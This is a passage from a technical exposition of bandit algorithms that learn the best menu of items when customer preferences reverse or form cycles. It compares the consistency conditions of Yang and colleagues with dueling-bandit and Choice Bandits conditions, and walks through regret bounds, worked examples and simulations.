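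In the actual example, Nikon has 0.35 of 0.90, well under half. With menus of three, any member below half can lose to another member, but only if the third item is an outsider that earns little, as Shoes did in the menu with Nikon and Canon. Yang and colleagues present their general examples of reversals and cycles as possible for any k above 2. This is true for some valuations of the members on s*, but not all.

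### Menus of two

When menus are pairs, one member of the optimal set, call it item 1, must contribute at least half of the set's total. By the argument above, item 1 beats every outsider, and it also beats the other member, item 2, unless the two are tied. Without a tie, item 1 is therefore a *Condorcet winner*, an item that beats every other in pairwise comparison. Many methods for learning from comparisons assume that such a winner exists, but for pairs it follows from the weak condition.

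The weak condition allows no reversals in pairs. It allows cycles, but only among items other than item 1. Item 2 can be part of a cycle only in a narrow range of cases, because an outsider that beats it must have a valuation above item 2's on s* and below item 1's.

Yang and colleagues test their learning method on an example of this kind, with ten items and customers who can also take nothing. When offered the optimal pair, 47% of customers choose item 1, 45% choose item 2, and 8% take neither. Fewer than half of all customers choose item 1, but 51% of those who take an item do. For every other pair, 10% of customers take neither item.

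Items 4, 5 and 6 form a cycle. Item 5 beats item 4, item 6 beats item 5, and item 4 beats item 6, each by 0.60 to 0.30. Item 3 is misleading because its valuation against each of the seven weaker outsiders is 0.675, higher than item 1 or item 2 has against any item, yet it loses to both of them by 0.475 to 0.425.

The 2021 paper opens with a cycle among A, B and C, in which a person chooses from sets of two. If these are the only items, the weak condition excludes the cycle, because the result for pairs requires one of the three to beat the other two. The condition can allow the cycle only if some fourth item beats all three. The same restriction applies to an example the 2023 version cites from Tversky's research, in which evaluators who compared college applicants two at a time showed the same pattern.

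In many such experiments, people also have to choose one of the two items. Every pair then has a total of 1, so all pairs are equally good and a learner that counts acceptances cannot distinguish them. The condition is informative for pairs only when people can decline both items.

The restriction may also matter for the later *PRISM* paper by Yang and colleagues. If the assumption in that paper is the weak condition under another name, it allows cycles in pairwise feedback only below an item that beats everything else.

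### Limiting the number of reversals instead

Economists have also weakened consistency by allowing the choice between two items to reverse a limited number of times as a menu grows. *Choice by Rejection* (Bhardwaj and Manocha, 2021) compares three such limits for a person who takes exactly one item from every menu. Samuelson's weak axiom permits no reversals. A weaker axiom, which Manzini and Mariotti introduced in 2007, permits one. Under this axiom, a person who takes x from the pair {x, y} and from some larger menu containing both never takes y from a menu that includes the pair and lies within the larger menu. Bhardwaj and Manocha's own model permits two reversals.

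Their example is a committee hiring an economist. The committee first rejects any applicant whose publications are worse than another applicant's and not better than anyone's. It then picks the remaining applicant who ranks highest overall, where the overall ranking from best to worst is x, y, z, w. On publications, z is better than x and x is better than w, but y works in a different field and cannot be compared with them.

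1. From {x, y}, the committee rejects nobody and takes x.
2. When z applies too, x has the worst comparable publications. The committee rejects x and takes y.
3. When w also applies, w is now the one with the worst publications. The committee rejects w instead, x survives, and the committee takes x again.

The committee applies two fixed criteria in a fixed order, yet its choice still goes from x to y and back. Yang and colleagues' condition requires each item in the optimal set to be valued at least as highly in any other menu that contains it as it is in the optimal set. It does not limit how often two items outside that set change order. When all menus are the same size, there is no intermediate menu on which to count reversals.

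### The three conditions compared

A total order excludes all reversals and cycles, but it does not guarantee that the optimal set contains the highest-ranked items. Suppose menus are pairs, and X has a valuation of 0.45 on both {X, Y} and {X, Z}, where Y has 0.40 and Z has 0.35. On {Y, Z}, Y has 0.50 and Z has 0.40. X beats Y and Z, and Y beats Z, so there is a total order. The best menu is nevertheless {Y, Z}, whose valuations sum to 0.90, compared with 0.85 for {X, Y} and 0.80 for {X, Z}. This example breaks the weak condition because Y has a lower valuation on {X, Y} than on the optimal set.

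The strong condition allows more inconsistency than its name suggests. In the following example, all six possible swaps meet its requirements for the ranking A, B, C, D:

| Menu | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | 0.70 |
| {A, B, D} | 0.42 | 0.22 | – | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| {A, C, D} | 0.43 | – | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| {B, C, D} | – | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

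D is an outsider that beats both B and C when A is absent. B beats C on the optimal set and C beats D on {A, C, D}, so B, C and D form a cycle. In the previous section's example, two members reverse under the strong condition.

Two outsiders can also reverse under the strong condition. Suppose a logit model gives two outsiders nearly the same weight, and all other weights are well apart. On one menu that contains both, moving a little valuation from the stronger outsider to the weaker is enough to change their order. This change doesn't violate the strong condition, because the condition compares only menus that differ by one item, and any swap on this menu brings in a third item of clearly different weight.

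Pairwise comparisons are an exception, because the strong condition rules out all cycles among them. Suppose i ranks above j and m. If i replaces the winner of the comparison between j and m, the strong condition implies that i does at least as well as the winner did and the loser does no better than before, so i beats the loser. A cycle of three would require the loser to beat i. Without ties, any longer cycle of pairwise comparisons contains a cycle of three, so longer cycles are impossible too.

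With larger menus, the strong condition differs from the weak one mainly in how far an outsider's valuation can rise. Under the strong condition, a member that takes an outsider's place must have at least as high a valuation as the outsider had. The camera example fails this test because Digital Camera has a valuation of 0.83 beside Shoes and Keyboard, while Nikon in its place would have 0.35. Ranking Digital Camera above Nikon doesn't help, because replacing Nikon with Digital Camera in the optimal set lowers the total from 0.90 to 0.85.

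The table applies to menus of three or more items when there are enough outsiders to fill them. Strong consistency implies weak consistency, so the exceptions in the last column also hold for the strong condition. "Half" means half of the optimal set's total.

| Pattern | Total order | Strong condition | Weak condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outsiders reverse | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two members reverse | No | Yes | Yes, unless one of them contributes half |
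| Cycle | No | Yes | Yes, but not through a member that contributes half |
| An outsider beats a member | Yes, but then the member never beats it | Yes | Yes, unless the member contributes half |
| An outsider does better than a member would in its place | Yes | No | Yes |

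## How a learner finds the optimal set without a ranking

### Why averages over random menus mislead

A learner can look for the optimal set in a simple way by offering menus at random, averaging each item's rewards, and then offering only the k items with the highest averages. This works if customers follow the multinomial logit model, because an item with a larger weight does better than one with a smaller weight, both when they share a menu and when one replaces the other, so its average is higher.

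Picking the three items with the highest average valuations over random menus fails in the camera example. Digital Camera averages 0.482, while Nikon, Canon and Sony, whose valuations never change, average 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25. The learner therefore picks Digital Camera, Nikon and Canon, and earns 0.85 per round instead of the optimal set's 0.90. More random menus would make the averages more precise but wouldn't change the choice, so the learner would keep losing 0.05 per round.

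Digital Camera's average valuation is taken over random menus, which often include Shoes or Keyboard. On a menu with Nikon and Canon, its valuation is only 0.20, lower than Sony's would be in its place.

One might hope to fix this by discarding weak items early, so that the later averages come from better company. Simchowitz, Jamieson and Recht (2016), in *Best-of-K Bandits*, propose an algorithm of this kind, called *Stagewise Elimination*. It sorts items into accepted, rejected and undecided, and each stage has three steps:

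1. Split the undecided items at random into menus of k, offer those menus, and repeat with new random splits. The number of repetitions doubles from stage to stage.
2. Average each undecided item's results and put a confidence interval around the average.
3. Accept an item if its interval lies clearly above that of the best item that would miss out, and reject it if its interval lies clearly below that of the last item that would get in.

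The algorithm never reverses a decision. If fewer than k undecided items remain, it fills the rest of the menu with rejected ones. Simchowitz and his co-authors prove that the method works when customers' interest in each item is independent of their interest in the others. In that case, averages over random menus put the undecided items in the right order.

In the camera example, the algorithm will most likely reject Shoes and Keyboard first. Digital Camera then always appears with two of the brands, and its average falls to 0.25, level with Sony's. Nikon is well ahead of both, so the algorithm accepts it next and stops testing it. The three undecided items then share a menu on which Canon and Digital Camera both have 0.30 and Sony has 0.25, and the algorithm rejects Sony. If the algorithm instead accepts Canon in the same stage as Nikon, Sony loses by more. Sony and Digital Camera then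 share a menu with a rejected item, and Digital Camera leads by 0.59 to 0.25. In both cases, the algorithm permanently rejects Sony without making a statistical error.

Simchowitz and colleagues give an example, with menus of two items, in which the best menu is hard to find. Item 1 appeals to a random half of customers, item 2 appeals to exactly the other half, and every other item appeals independently to three quarters. The pair {1, 2} satisfies everyone, while the other pairs satisfy at most 15/16. But on any other menu, items 1 and 2 look like the two weakest. A generalization of this example forces a learner to try nearly every menu.

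The weak condition excludes the example. Suppose each customer takes at most one item and flips a coin when two items appeal to them. Item 1 then has a valuation of 0.5 on the best menu and 0.3125 beside a third item. The condition requires the second valuation to be at least 0.5.

### One index per item

Yang and colleagues analyse a method that never discards an item. It belongs to a standard family of bandit algorithms that score each option by an *upper confidence bound*, an optimistic estimate of its reward. Let $N_i$ be the number of times the learner has offered item i, and $C_i$ the total reward from those offers. The item's *index* is

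$$UCB_i = \frac{C_i}{N_i} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \log T}{N_i}},$$

where T is the planned number of rounds and α is a constant, normally 2. The first term is the item's average reward so far. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the learner gathers data. With T = 100,000, the bonus is 0.48 after 100 offers, 0.15 after 1,000 and 0.05 after 10,000.

The algorithm is short:

1. Set every index to infinity, and every $N_i$ and $C_i$ to zero.
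2. Offer the k items with the highest indices, breaking ties at random.
3. For each item on the menu, add 1 to $N_i$ and add the observed reward to $C_i$.
4. Recompute the indices of those k items. Leave the other indices as they are.
5. Return to step 2 until T rounds are over.

If rewards can be as large as B instead of 1, the learner multiplies the bonus by B. With 20 items and menus of ten, the learner stores only 20 counts and 20 totals, even though there are 184,756 possible menus.

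Like the random averages, the algorithm does not account for which other items were on the menu. But here the learner uses the current indices to choose each menu, so the averages increasingly reflect menus like the one it is settling on. Practitioners already used this method as a heuristic when preferences were inconsistent, and Yang and colleagues prove that it works under the weak condition.

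### How Digital Camera loses its place

In the first rounds of the camera example, the bonuses are much larger than the differences between averages, so the learner tries many combinations. Digital Camera sometimes appears with Shoes or Keyboard and earns a high average, but Shoes and Keyboard earn almost no reward themselves. After 100 offers, each of those two has an index of about 0.49, nearly all of it bonus, and the learner offers them less and less often.

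Digital Camera then appears mostly with Nikon and Canon, where its valuation is 0.20. Suppose it averaged 0.48 over its first 100 offers and 0.20 afterwards. The early successes would count for less as offers accumulated, so its average would fall to 0.34 after 200 offers in total and to Sony's 0.25 after 560.

Sony's index meanwhile stays where it was when Sony last appeared, because the learner updates only the items on the menu. As soon as Digital Camera's index falls below Sony's, Sony replaces it in the third place on the menu. Sony's index then falls until Digital Camera returns, and the two continue to alternate. But Sony's average stays near 0.25 while Digital Camera's falls towards 0.20. Digital Camera therefore needs a larger bonus to match Sony's index, and its bonus is larger only if the learner has offered it less often.

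If we assume that the two indices stay equal and ignore random fluctuations, then with T = 100,000, Digital Camera gets the third place about 6,500 times and Sony gets it more than 90,000 times. The total regret, including that from testing Shoes and Keyboard, is roughly 500. A learner that had committed to the random averages would have a regret of about 5,000 over the same period.

Yang and colleagues simulate this example for 3,000 rounds and plot the indices. Nearly all of them fall together at first. Nikon's and Canon's then level off above the rest, which keep falling.

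### Why the method works

The usual analysis of upper confidence bounds assumes that each item has a fixed expected reward, to which its average observed reward converges. Here an item's expected reward depends on the menu, so the average may not converge. The proof instead tracks the indices directly.

Whatever menus the learner chooses, an item's total reward stays close to the sum of its valuations on those menus. Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a running sum of unpredictable deviations can drift, bounds the difference by $\sqrt{\alpha N_i \log T}$. In the 2023 version, Yang and colleagues prove that this bound holds for all items and rounds at once with probability at least 1 − 2/T. The bonus is just large enough to cover the difference, so an item's index is at least its average valuation on the menus where it has appeared.

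If an item is in the optimal set, the weak condition implies that each of those valuations is at least as high as the item's valuation on $s^*$. Its index therefore never drops below $P(a|s^*)$. For example, Sony's index stays at or above 0.25 whichever menus the learner tries.

The next step explains why the indices fall together. Let ρ(t) be the lowest index that any item on the menu has had up to round t. This common level can only fall. Items on the current menu have indices at or above it. For every item i off the menu, Lemma 1 of the 2021 paper shows that

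$$\rho(t)\Big(1 - \frac{1}{N_i}\Big) \;\le\; UCB_i(t) \;\le\; \rho(t).$$

The lower limit holds because the item's index was at or above the common level when the learner last offered it, and one more observation can reduce the index only slightly. After 100 offers, the index can be at most 1% below the common level.

The upper limit follows from the most recent round in which the lowest index on the menu equaled ρ(t). Every item left off that menu had an index no higher than ρ(t), or the learner would have chosen it. Every later menu has contained only items with indices above ρ(t), so the items left off have stayed off and their indices haven't changed.

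Together, these two facts give Corollary 5 of the paper, which states that once the common level falls below $P(a|s^*)$, member a is on the menu and stays there in every later round. Its index is then above the level, while every item off the menu has an index at or below the level, so a must be on the menu. Nikon stays on the menu once the level drops below 0.35, and Canon once it drops below 0.30.

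It remains to show that the level falls quickly enough. Suppose it is still at v or above after t rounds. Then every item has an index of about v or more, and its rewards have to support that index. Adding up over all items gives

$$k\,t\,v \;\le\; \text{(sum of the valuations of all items offered)} \;+\; 2\sqrt{\alpha k n t \log T} \;+\; n v.$$

The left side grows in proportion to t, while the second term on the right grows only with the square root of t. The inequality therefore eventually fails unless the items on offer have an average valuation of at least v.

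If v = 0.35 in the camera example, with α = 2 and T = 100,000, the left side is 1.05t. No menu has a total above 0.90, so the inequality becomes 0.15t ≤ 40.7√t + 2.1. This fails after about 73,700 rounds, so Nikon must have a permanent place by then. The rough estimate of equal indices suggests that this happens after about 4,000 rounds, much sooner than the guarantee.

The same calculation doesn't work for Canon, because 3 × 0.30 is exactly the optimal set's total of 0.90. It can't work for Sony either, because the three members always have indices of at least 0.25, so the common level never falls below 0.25 and Sony never gets a guaranteed place. For these items, the proof works by counting the rounds the learner spends on suboptimal menus.

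The idea is easiest to see when all members have the same valuation on s*. Let M be the number of suboptimal rounds, and let ε be the gap between the totals of the best menu and the second best. Outsiders appear only in those M rounds, which limits how much data can keep their indices high. The same summation then shows that the regret is at most about $2\sqrt{\alpha k n M \log T}$. But every suboptimal round costs at least ε, so the regret is also at least εM. A quantity that grows with M cannot stay below one that grows with √M for long. Combining the two gives

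$$M \;\lesssim\; \frac{4\alpha k n \log T}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad R(T) \;\lesssim\; \frac{4\alpha k n \log T}{\epsilon}.$$

When members have different valuations, each one stronger than the weakest contributes extra regret equal to the amount by which its valuation on s* exceeds the weakest member's, multiplied by the number of suboptimal rounds before its place becomes permanent. Bounding this regret adds further factors of k.

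### What the bounds guarantee

Theorem 3 of the 2021 paper puts the pieces together. For α of at least 2,

$$R(T) \;\le\; n + \big(8 + 30\sqrt{k}\big)\,\frac{\alpha n k^{3/2} \log T}{\epsilon},$$

which is of order $k^2 n \log T/\epsilon$. Since ε can be tiny when there are many menus, Yang and colleagues also prove a bound that does not involve it, of order $k^2\sqrt{nT \log T}$. Both depend on the number of items, n, while a learner that treats menus as unrelated faces a cost that grows with the number of menus. For fixed ε, the first bound also grows only with the logarithm of T, so the average loss per round goes to zero.

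The constants make both regret bounds uninformative for the camera example at T = 100,000. With n = 6, k = 3, ε = 0.05 and α = 2, the first bound is about 861,000, more than eight times the number of rounds. The second is about 515,000. A learner that offered the worst menu, {Sony, Shoes, Keyboard}, in every round would lose only 63,000, because that menu still earns 0.27 per round.

The first bound falls below T only after about a million rounds. It takes about 25 million rounds for the bound to guarantee less regret than that of a learner permanently stuck on Digital Camera, Nikon and Canon. The estimated regret of 500 suggests that the algorithm does far better than its guarantee in this example, but the theorem cannot prove this.

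The k² order of the first bound is also uncertain. The 2021 proof relies on a certain sum over members of the optimal set being at most 2, but the lemma it cites limits a different sum. If all members but one have the same valuation on s* and the last is lower by ε, the first sum equals k − 1. This is within the limit when k is 3, but the step is invalid for larger menus. Yang and colleagues omit the step from the 2023 version and give the bound as $k^3 n \log T/\epsilon$, with an explicit constant of 35α. For the camera example, this comes to about 2.6 million. The bound without ε keeps its order, $k^2\sqrt{nT \log T}$.

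### How much regret is unavoidable

Yang and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order $n \log T/(k\epsilon)$ on at least some problems where customers accept at most one item, and at least order $n \log T/\epsilon$ on at least some problems where customers can accept several.

Both come from a family of problems in which k − 1 items always belong to the optimal set and the learner must find the last member among n candidates. When customers accept at most one item, each member has a valuation of 1/(k+1) on every menu, and every other item's valuation is lower by ε. To rule out a candidate, the learner must offer it about $\log T/(k\epsilon^2)$ times, losing ε each time. When customers can accept several items, the valuations can be close to 1/2, where yes/no answers are noisiest, so the learner needs about k times as many offers to detect the same difference.

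In both cases, the lower and upper bounds depend on n, T and ε in the same way, so Yang and colleagues call the algorithm near-optimal when k is constant. With the k³ upper bound, however, the bounds differ by a factor of k⁴ when customers accept at most one item and k³ when they can accept several. For a page with ten slots, those factors are 10,000 and 1,000.

A more basic limitation is that every item in these problems has the same valuation on every menu, so there is a total order. The problems show how hard it is to find the best items when a fixed ranking exists, but not how much harder, if at all, the task becomes when preferences reverse or form cycles. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that a stronger lower bound is possible, but no one yet knows whether giving up the total order makes learning harder.

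### Four simulations

Yang and colleagues test the algorithm with α = 2 in four simulated environments. They compare it with Stagewise Elimination and with an algorithm that Agrawal and co-authors designed in 2019 for the multinomial logit.

| Environment | Items | Menu size | Possible menus | Total order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 20 | 10 | 184,756 | Yes |
| Random utility with Gaussian noise | 20 | 5 | 15,504 | Yes |
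| Preference matrix | 10 | 2 | 45 | No |
| Random valuations that satisfy the weak condition | 10 | 5 | 252 | No |

The upper-confidence-bound algorithm has the lowest average regret over five runs in all four environments. The other algorithms do relatively well in the environments that suit their assumptions. In the two environments without a total order, Stagewise Elimination discards a member of the optimal set, and its regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

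In the preference matrix, the misleading item 3 averages 0.619 over random pairs, while the two members of the optimal set average 0.541 and 0.539, so the top two items by average are item 3 and only one member. Yang and colleagues found this environment the hardest, although it has the fewest menus.

In the logit environment, the gap ε can be very small even when the ranking is clear. The weights fall in even steps from 0.96 to 0.20, and taking nothing has a weight of 1. Replacing the tenth item with the eleventh lowers the menu's total from 0.8864 to 0.8858, so ε is about 0.0005. A bound that divides by ε is therefore very large, even though the learner loses almost nothing by confusing the two menus.

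The comparison with Stagewise Elimination is somewhat unfair. Simchowitz and colleagues designed it to identify the best menu with few observations, not to keep losses low while learning, and they prove that it works only for independent items. Its failure shows that early elimination is risky when preferences are inconsistent, but the simulations include no other methods built for inconsistent preferences, so they don't show that the upper-confidence-bound algorithm beats such methods.

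In the random utility environment, Yang and colleagues measure regret by the items' fixed utilities instead of by acceptances because that is easier to compute. Both measures are zero for the optimal set, but the size of the regret can't be compared with that in the other environments.

All the customers are simulated and satisfy the weak condition, so the results support the theorem only where it already applies. They suggest that its constants are pessimistic, but they don't show how quickly performance deteriorates when customers slightly violate the condition.

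### Comparison with menu-independent rewards

Much research on combinatorial bandits assumes that an item's valuation is the same on every menu. Its results show what a learner can achieve under this stronger assumption, and how much of the bound under the weak condition might be avoidable.

The comparison is especially direct because the standard algorithm for that setting, *combinatorial UCB* (CUCB), is almost the same as the one above. When any k items can form a menu, both algorithms offer the k items with the highest indices, though their bonuses differ slightly. *Near-Optimal Regret for Efficient Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that CUCB's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{knT \log T}$, and that no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{knT}$. Under the weak condition, the corresponding bound is larger by a factor of $k^{3/2}$, or about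 5 for menus of three and 32 for menus of ten.

Ye and his co-authors remove the $\sqrt{\log T}$ factor with a new algorithm called CMOSS. Its bonus is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_i}\,\ln^{+}\!\Big(\frac{kT}{n N_i}\Big)},$$

where ln⁺ is the natural logarithm, or zero if the logarithm would be negative. Since kT/n is the average number of offers per item over the whole period, an item's bonus disappears once the learner has offered it more often than that. In a test with 30 items and menus of ten, CMOSS took only slightly longer per round than CUCB, and about a tenth as long as an older algorithm whose bound also lacks the log T factor.

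This improvement probably does not carry over directly to the weak condition. Ye and colleagues explain that the log T factor comes from requiring every item's true mean to stay within its confidence interval, a requirement that CMOSS drops. But the proof for inconsistent preferences depends on a similar requirement, that a member's index never falls below its valuation on s*. If the bonus disappeared and a member's samples were low by chance, the learner could wrongly drop it. A proof would have to show that such mistakes are rare or add little regret.

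Other work reduces computation. If any k items are allowed, the learner can find the best menu by sorting the indices, but the choice can be hard when the items must fit together, like the links of a route through a network. In *Oracle-Efficient Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Kim, Vojnović and Oh, 2025), the learner keeps the same menu until there is enough new data on one of its items, then chooses again. This reduces the number of times the learner has to choose a menu from T to order n log log(kT/n), while the regret bound grows only by a log log factor.

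| Algorithm | Can valuations depend on the menu? | Order of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bounds, Yang and colleagues | Yes, under the weak condition | $k^2\sqrt{nT \log T}$ |
| CUCB | No | $\sqrt{knT \log T}$ |
| Fewer menu choices, Kim and colleagues | No | $\sqrt{knT \log T}\,\log\log(kT/n)$ |
| CMOSS, Ye and colleagues | No | $(\log k)^2\sqrt{knT}$ |
| Lower limit for any algorithm | No | $\sqrt{knT}$ |

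Some algorithms also use correlations between items' rewards. The one in *Covariance-adapting algorithm for semi-bandits with application to sparse rewards* (Perrault, Perchet and Valko, 2020) adapts to the correlations in the data and learns faster when the problem is easier. Kim and colleagues combine this idea with choosing menus less often.

Correlation in this sense doesn't make preferences depend on the menu. The learner may see two running shoes succeed or fail together, but adding one to the menu doesn't change how often customers accept the other. These faster bounds therefore don't cover customers who choose only one of the two.

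## Other conditions for learning from comparisons

Weak optimal-set consistency suits a learner that has k slots to fill. Most research on inconsistent choices instead aims to find a single best item by comparing items two at a time. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys this problem. In each round, the learner shows two items and sees which one the person picks. The person cannot decline, so q(a, b) + q(b, a) = 1, where q(a, b) is the probability of picking a over b. Item a beats b if q(a, b) is above 1/2, and the *gap* between them is q(a, b) − 1/2.

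The regret of a round is the average of the gaps by which the best item beats the two items shown. It is zero only when the learner shows the best item against itself, which would waste a slot on a web page.

### From strong transitivity to a single winner

Three conditions on q, from strongest to weakest, are common in this literature:

- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: there is a ranking in which higher items beat lower ones, and whenever a ranks above b and b above c, q(a, c) is at least as large as both q(a, b) and q(b, c).
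- *Weak stochastic transitivity*, the condition Tversky tested: the relation "beats or ties" is transitive.
- *Existence of a Condorcet winner*: some item beats every other item.

Each of the following matrices satisfies one condition and fails the next stronger one. The rows and columns are items A, B and C, plus D in the last matrix. Each entry is the probability that a person picks the row item over the column item.

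$$Q_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.6&0.8\\0.4&0.5&0.7\\0.2&0.3&0.5\end{pmatrix}\quad Q_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.6&0.6\\0.4&0.5&0.7\\0.4&0.3&0.5\end{pmatrix}\quad Q_3=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.6&0.6&0.6\\0.4&0.5&0.7&0.3\\0.4&0.3&0.5&0.7\\0.4&0.7&0.3&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

$Q_1$ satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, because A beats C more often than A beats B or B beats C. It fails the still stricter multinomial logit model, which requires the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. That product is 1.5 × 2.33 ≈ 3.5, but the odds of A over C are 4.

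$Q_2$ changes only the comparison of A with C. The ranking A, B, C still holds, but A now beats C less often than B beats C, which violates the strong condition. This can happen if B and C are similar products, so people can easily see which is better, while A is a different kind of product.

In $Q_3$, A beats every other item, but the other three form a cycle in which B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. Without A, $Q_3$ has no Condorcet winner. The example needs a fourth item because a winner and only two others would leave a single comparison, which cannot form a cycle.

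Early algorithms relied on the strong condition. *Interleaved Filtering* (Yue and co-authors, 2012) assumes both this condition and that the gap between a and c is at most the sum of the gaps between a and b and between b and c. Its expected regret is of order n log T/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best item and any other. The next algorithm, *Beat the Mean*, allows the gap between a and c to be smaller than the strong condition requires, by up to a factor γ. Any ranking of finitely many items without ties satisfies this for some γ, but the regret bound grows in proportion to γ⁷. For $Q_2$, γ is 2, so the bound is 128 times as large as it would be under the strong condition with the same Δ.

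Later algorithms avoid this penalty and assume only a Condorcet winner. *Relative UCB*, which adapts upper confidence bounds to pairwise choices, has regret of order n² + n log T. *Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence* has regret of order n log T, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues report that its leading constant is the best possible, whether there is a total order or only a Condorcet winner. Dropping the assumption of a total order therefore doesn't increase long-run regret for a learner looking for one best item. Yang and colleagues' lower bound leaves open whether the same is true for a learner looking for the best menu.

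Over shorter periods, how the losing items compare with each other can matter a lot. To rule out an item, the learner needs only one opponent that clearly beats it. Under the strong condition, the Condorcet winner is always the strongest opponent, but in $Q_2$ the strongest opponent of C is B. The number of comparisons needed to detect a gap is roughly proportional to one over the gap squared. Since B's gap over C is 0.2 and A's is 0.1, the learner can rule out C with about a quarter as many comparisons by using B instead of A.

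Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, turn this idea into an algorithm. The algorithm searches for a strong opponent for each remaining candidate among all the items, including eliminated ones, and then drops the worst-scoring eighth of the candidates. The search uses comparisons too, so it helps only if strong opponents are numerous or easy to spot. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm never uses more comparisons than the known bound for testing every item against the winner, and it can use far fewer when the winner is nearly tied with another item. Saad and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that the trade-off between searching and testing is unavoidable.

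### One item that is best on every menu

Pairwise conditions do not restrict what happens when three or more items appear together. Agarwal, Johnson and Agarwal (2020), in *Choice Bandits*, extend the idea of a Condorcet winner to larger menus. Their learner offers up to k items, and the person picks exactly one. The *generalized Condorcet condition* requires a unique item a* such that, on every menu s that contains it,

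$$P(a^*|s) > P(b|s) \quad \text{for every other item } b \text{ on } s.$$

Pairs count as menus, so a* is also a Condorcet winner. Random utility models with independent, identically distributed noise satisfy the condition if one item has the highest fixed utility. Preferences among the other items may reverse and form cycles freely, as long as a* is more likely to be chosen than any of them whenever it is on the menu.

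Regret again compares each item on the menu with the best one:

$$r(s) = \sum_{b \in s} \big( P(a^*|s \cup \{a^*\}) - P(b|s \cup \{a^*\}) \big).$$

Offering a* alone has no regret. The regret of a larger menu depends on how much less often people pick the other items than a*. Suppose people pick a* 51% of the time from any larger menu and pick the other items equally often. A menu of a* and one other item then has a regret of 0.02, but a menu of a* and four others has a regret of 1.55. If people instead follow a logit model in which a* has weight 1.1 and every other item has weight 1, the same two menus have regrets of 0.05 and 0.08.

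Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, *Winner Beats All*, estimates how often people pick each item over another when both are on the menu. It works through the items in repeated passes:

1. Choose an *anchor*, the item that, on current estimates, beats the most items not yet shown in this pass.
2. Offer the anchor with up to k − 1 *active* items that it appears to beat and that have not yet had their turn. Fill any spare places with other active items.
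3. Record the person's choice, and update the estimates that compare the items on the menu with the anchor.
4. Start a new pass once every active item has had its turn, or when the anchor appears to beat none of those left. Then decide again which items are active.

The decision in step 4 weighs the evidence against each item. Let $N_{ab}$ be the number of times people picked either a or b when both were on the menu with b as the anchor, and let $\hat P_{ab}$ be a's share of those choices. Item a becomes inactive if there is a set S of opponents, all currently beating it, for which

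$$\sum_{b \in S} N_{ab}\, d\big(\hat P_{ab}, \tfrac12\big) > |S| \log(nC) + \log t.$$

Here t is the number of menus offered so far, C is a constant, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the observed share is from an even split. If item a wins 30 of 100 choices against item b, the left side is 8.2. With ten items and C = 1, the right side is 2.3 + log t, so item a stays inactive until about the 370th menu. It then becomes active again unless the evidence against it has grown. The algorithm therefore never discards an item permanently, unlike the elimination method that discarded Sony in the camera example.

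The proof is difficult because how often people pick a* over b may depend on what else is on the menu, so the estimate has no fixed value to approach. But this rate has a lowest value across all menus, which the condition puts above 1/2, and Agarwal and colleagues show that the estimate is unlikely to stay below that value. Estimates for pairs that don't include a* may never settle, but the proof does not need them. The proof for upper confidence bounds under the weak condition also relies on a lower bound, which is the valuation that each member of the optimal set has on that set.

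For fixed gaps, Winner Beats All has regret at most of order n² log n + n log T, and no algorithm can do better than order n log T on every problem that satisfies the condition. Menu size does not appear directly in either bound, though it can affect the gaps.

Agarwal and colleagues ran simulations on eight choice models, three of them based on real data on sushi preferences and Irish elections. Winner Beats All had lower regret than an algorithm designed for the logit on all eight, including the two logit models. It also had lower regret on four of the eight models when it could offer five items instead of two.

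### Neither condition implies the other

The camera example satisfies the weak condition, but no item in it is best on every menu. Only Nikon and Digital Camera could qualify, and each loses to the other on some menu.

For the converse, suppose menus hold two items and customers may take one, both or neither:

| Menu | Valuations | Total |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A 0.50, B 0.45 | 0.95 |
| {A, C} or {A, D} | A 0.30, the other item 0.20 | 0.50 |
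| Any pair without A | 0.20 each | 0.40 |

A is the best item on every menu that includes it, so the generalized Condorcet condition holds. The weak condition fails because A falls from 0.50 on the optimal set to 0.30 elsewhere, and B falls from 0.45 to 0.20. This might happen with a printer and its ink cartridge.

For menus of two, the weak condition implies the other one, since without ties it guarantees a Condorcet winner. For menus of three, neither condition implies the other. The camera example shows this in one direction. For the other direction, suppose A, B and C have valuations of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 when offered together, and on every other menu A has 0.20 and all other items have 0.10. A is the best item on every menu that includes it, but its valuation halves on menus other than the optimal set.

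The two conditions also suit different goals, because knowing the best item does not tell a learner how to fill the other slots. Suppose item A has a valuation of 0.6 on every menu. The other items have a valuation of 0.5, except on one menu containing A, where they all have 0.55. A is easy to find, but the learner can find the best menu only by trying the menus that include A one by one. The best menu may not even contain the best item, as the earlier example with X, Y and Z showed. Another practical difference, noted by Yang and colleagues, is that Choice Bandits achieves small regret only if the learner can change the size of the menu.

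### Different targets, different answers

Yang and colleagues' ten-item simulation, in which customers see two items and can decline both, shows how far the possible targets can diverge. Its *preference matrix* gives the *margin* for each pair, meaning the share of customers who take the first item minus the share who take the second. The table summarizes each item's record against the other nine:

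| Item | Number of items it beats | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.176 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.339 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.072 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.072 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.094 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.106 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 0 | −0.117 |

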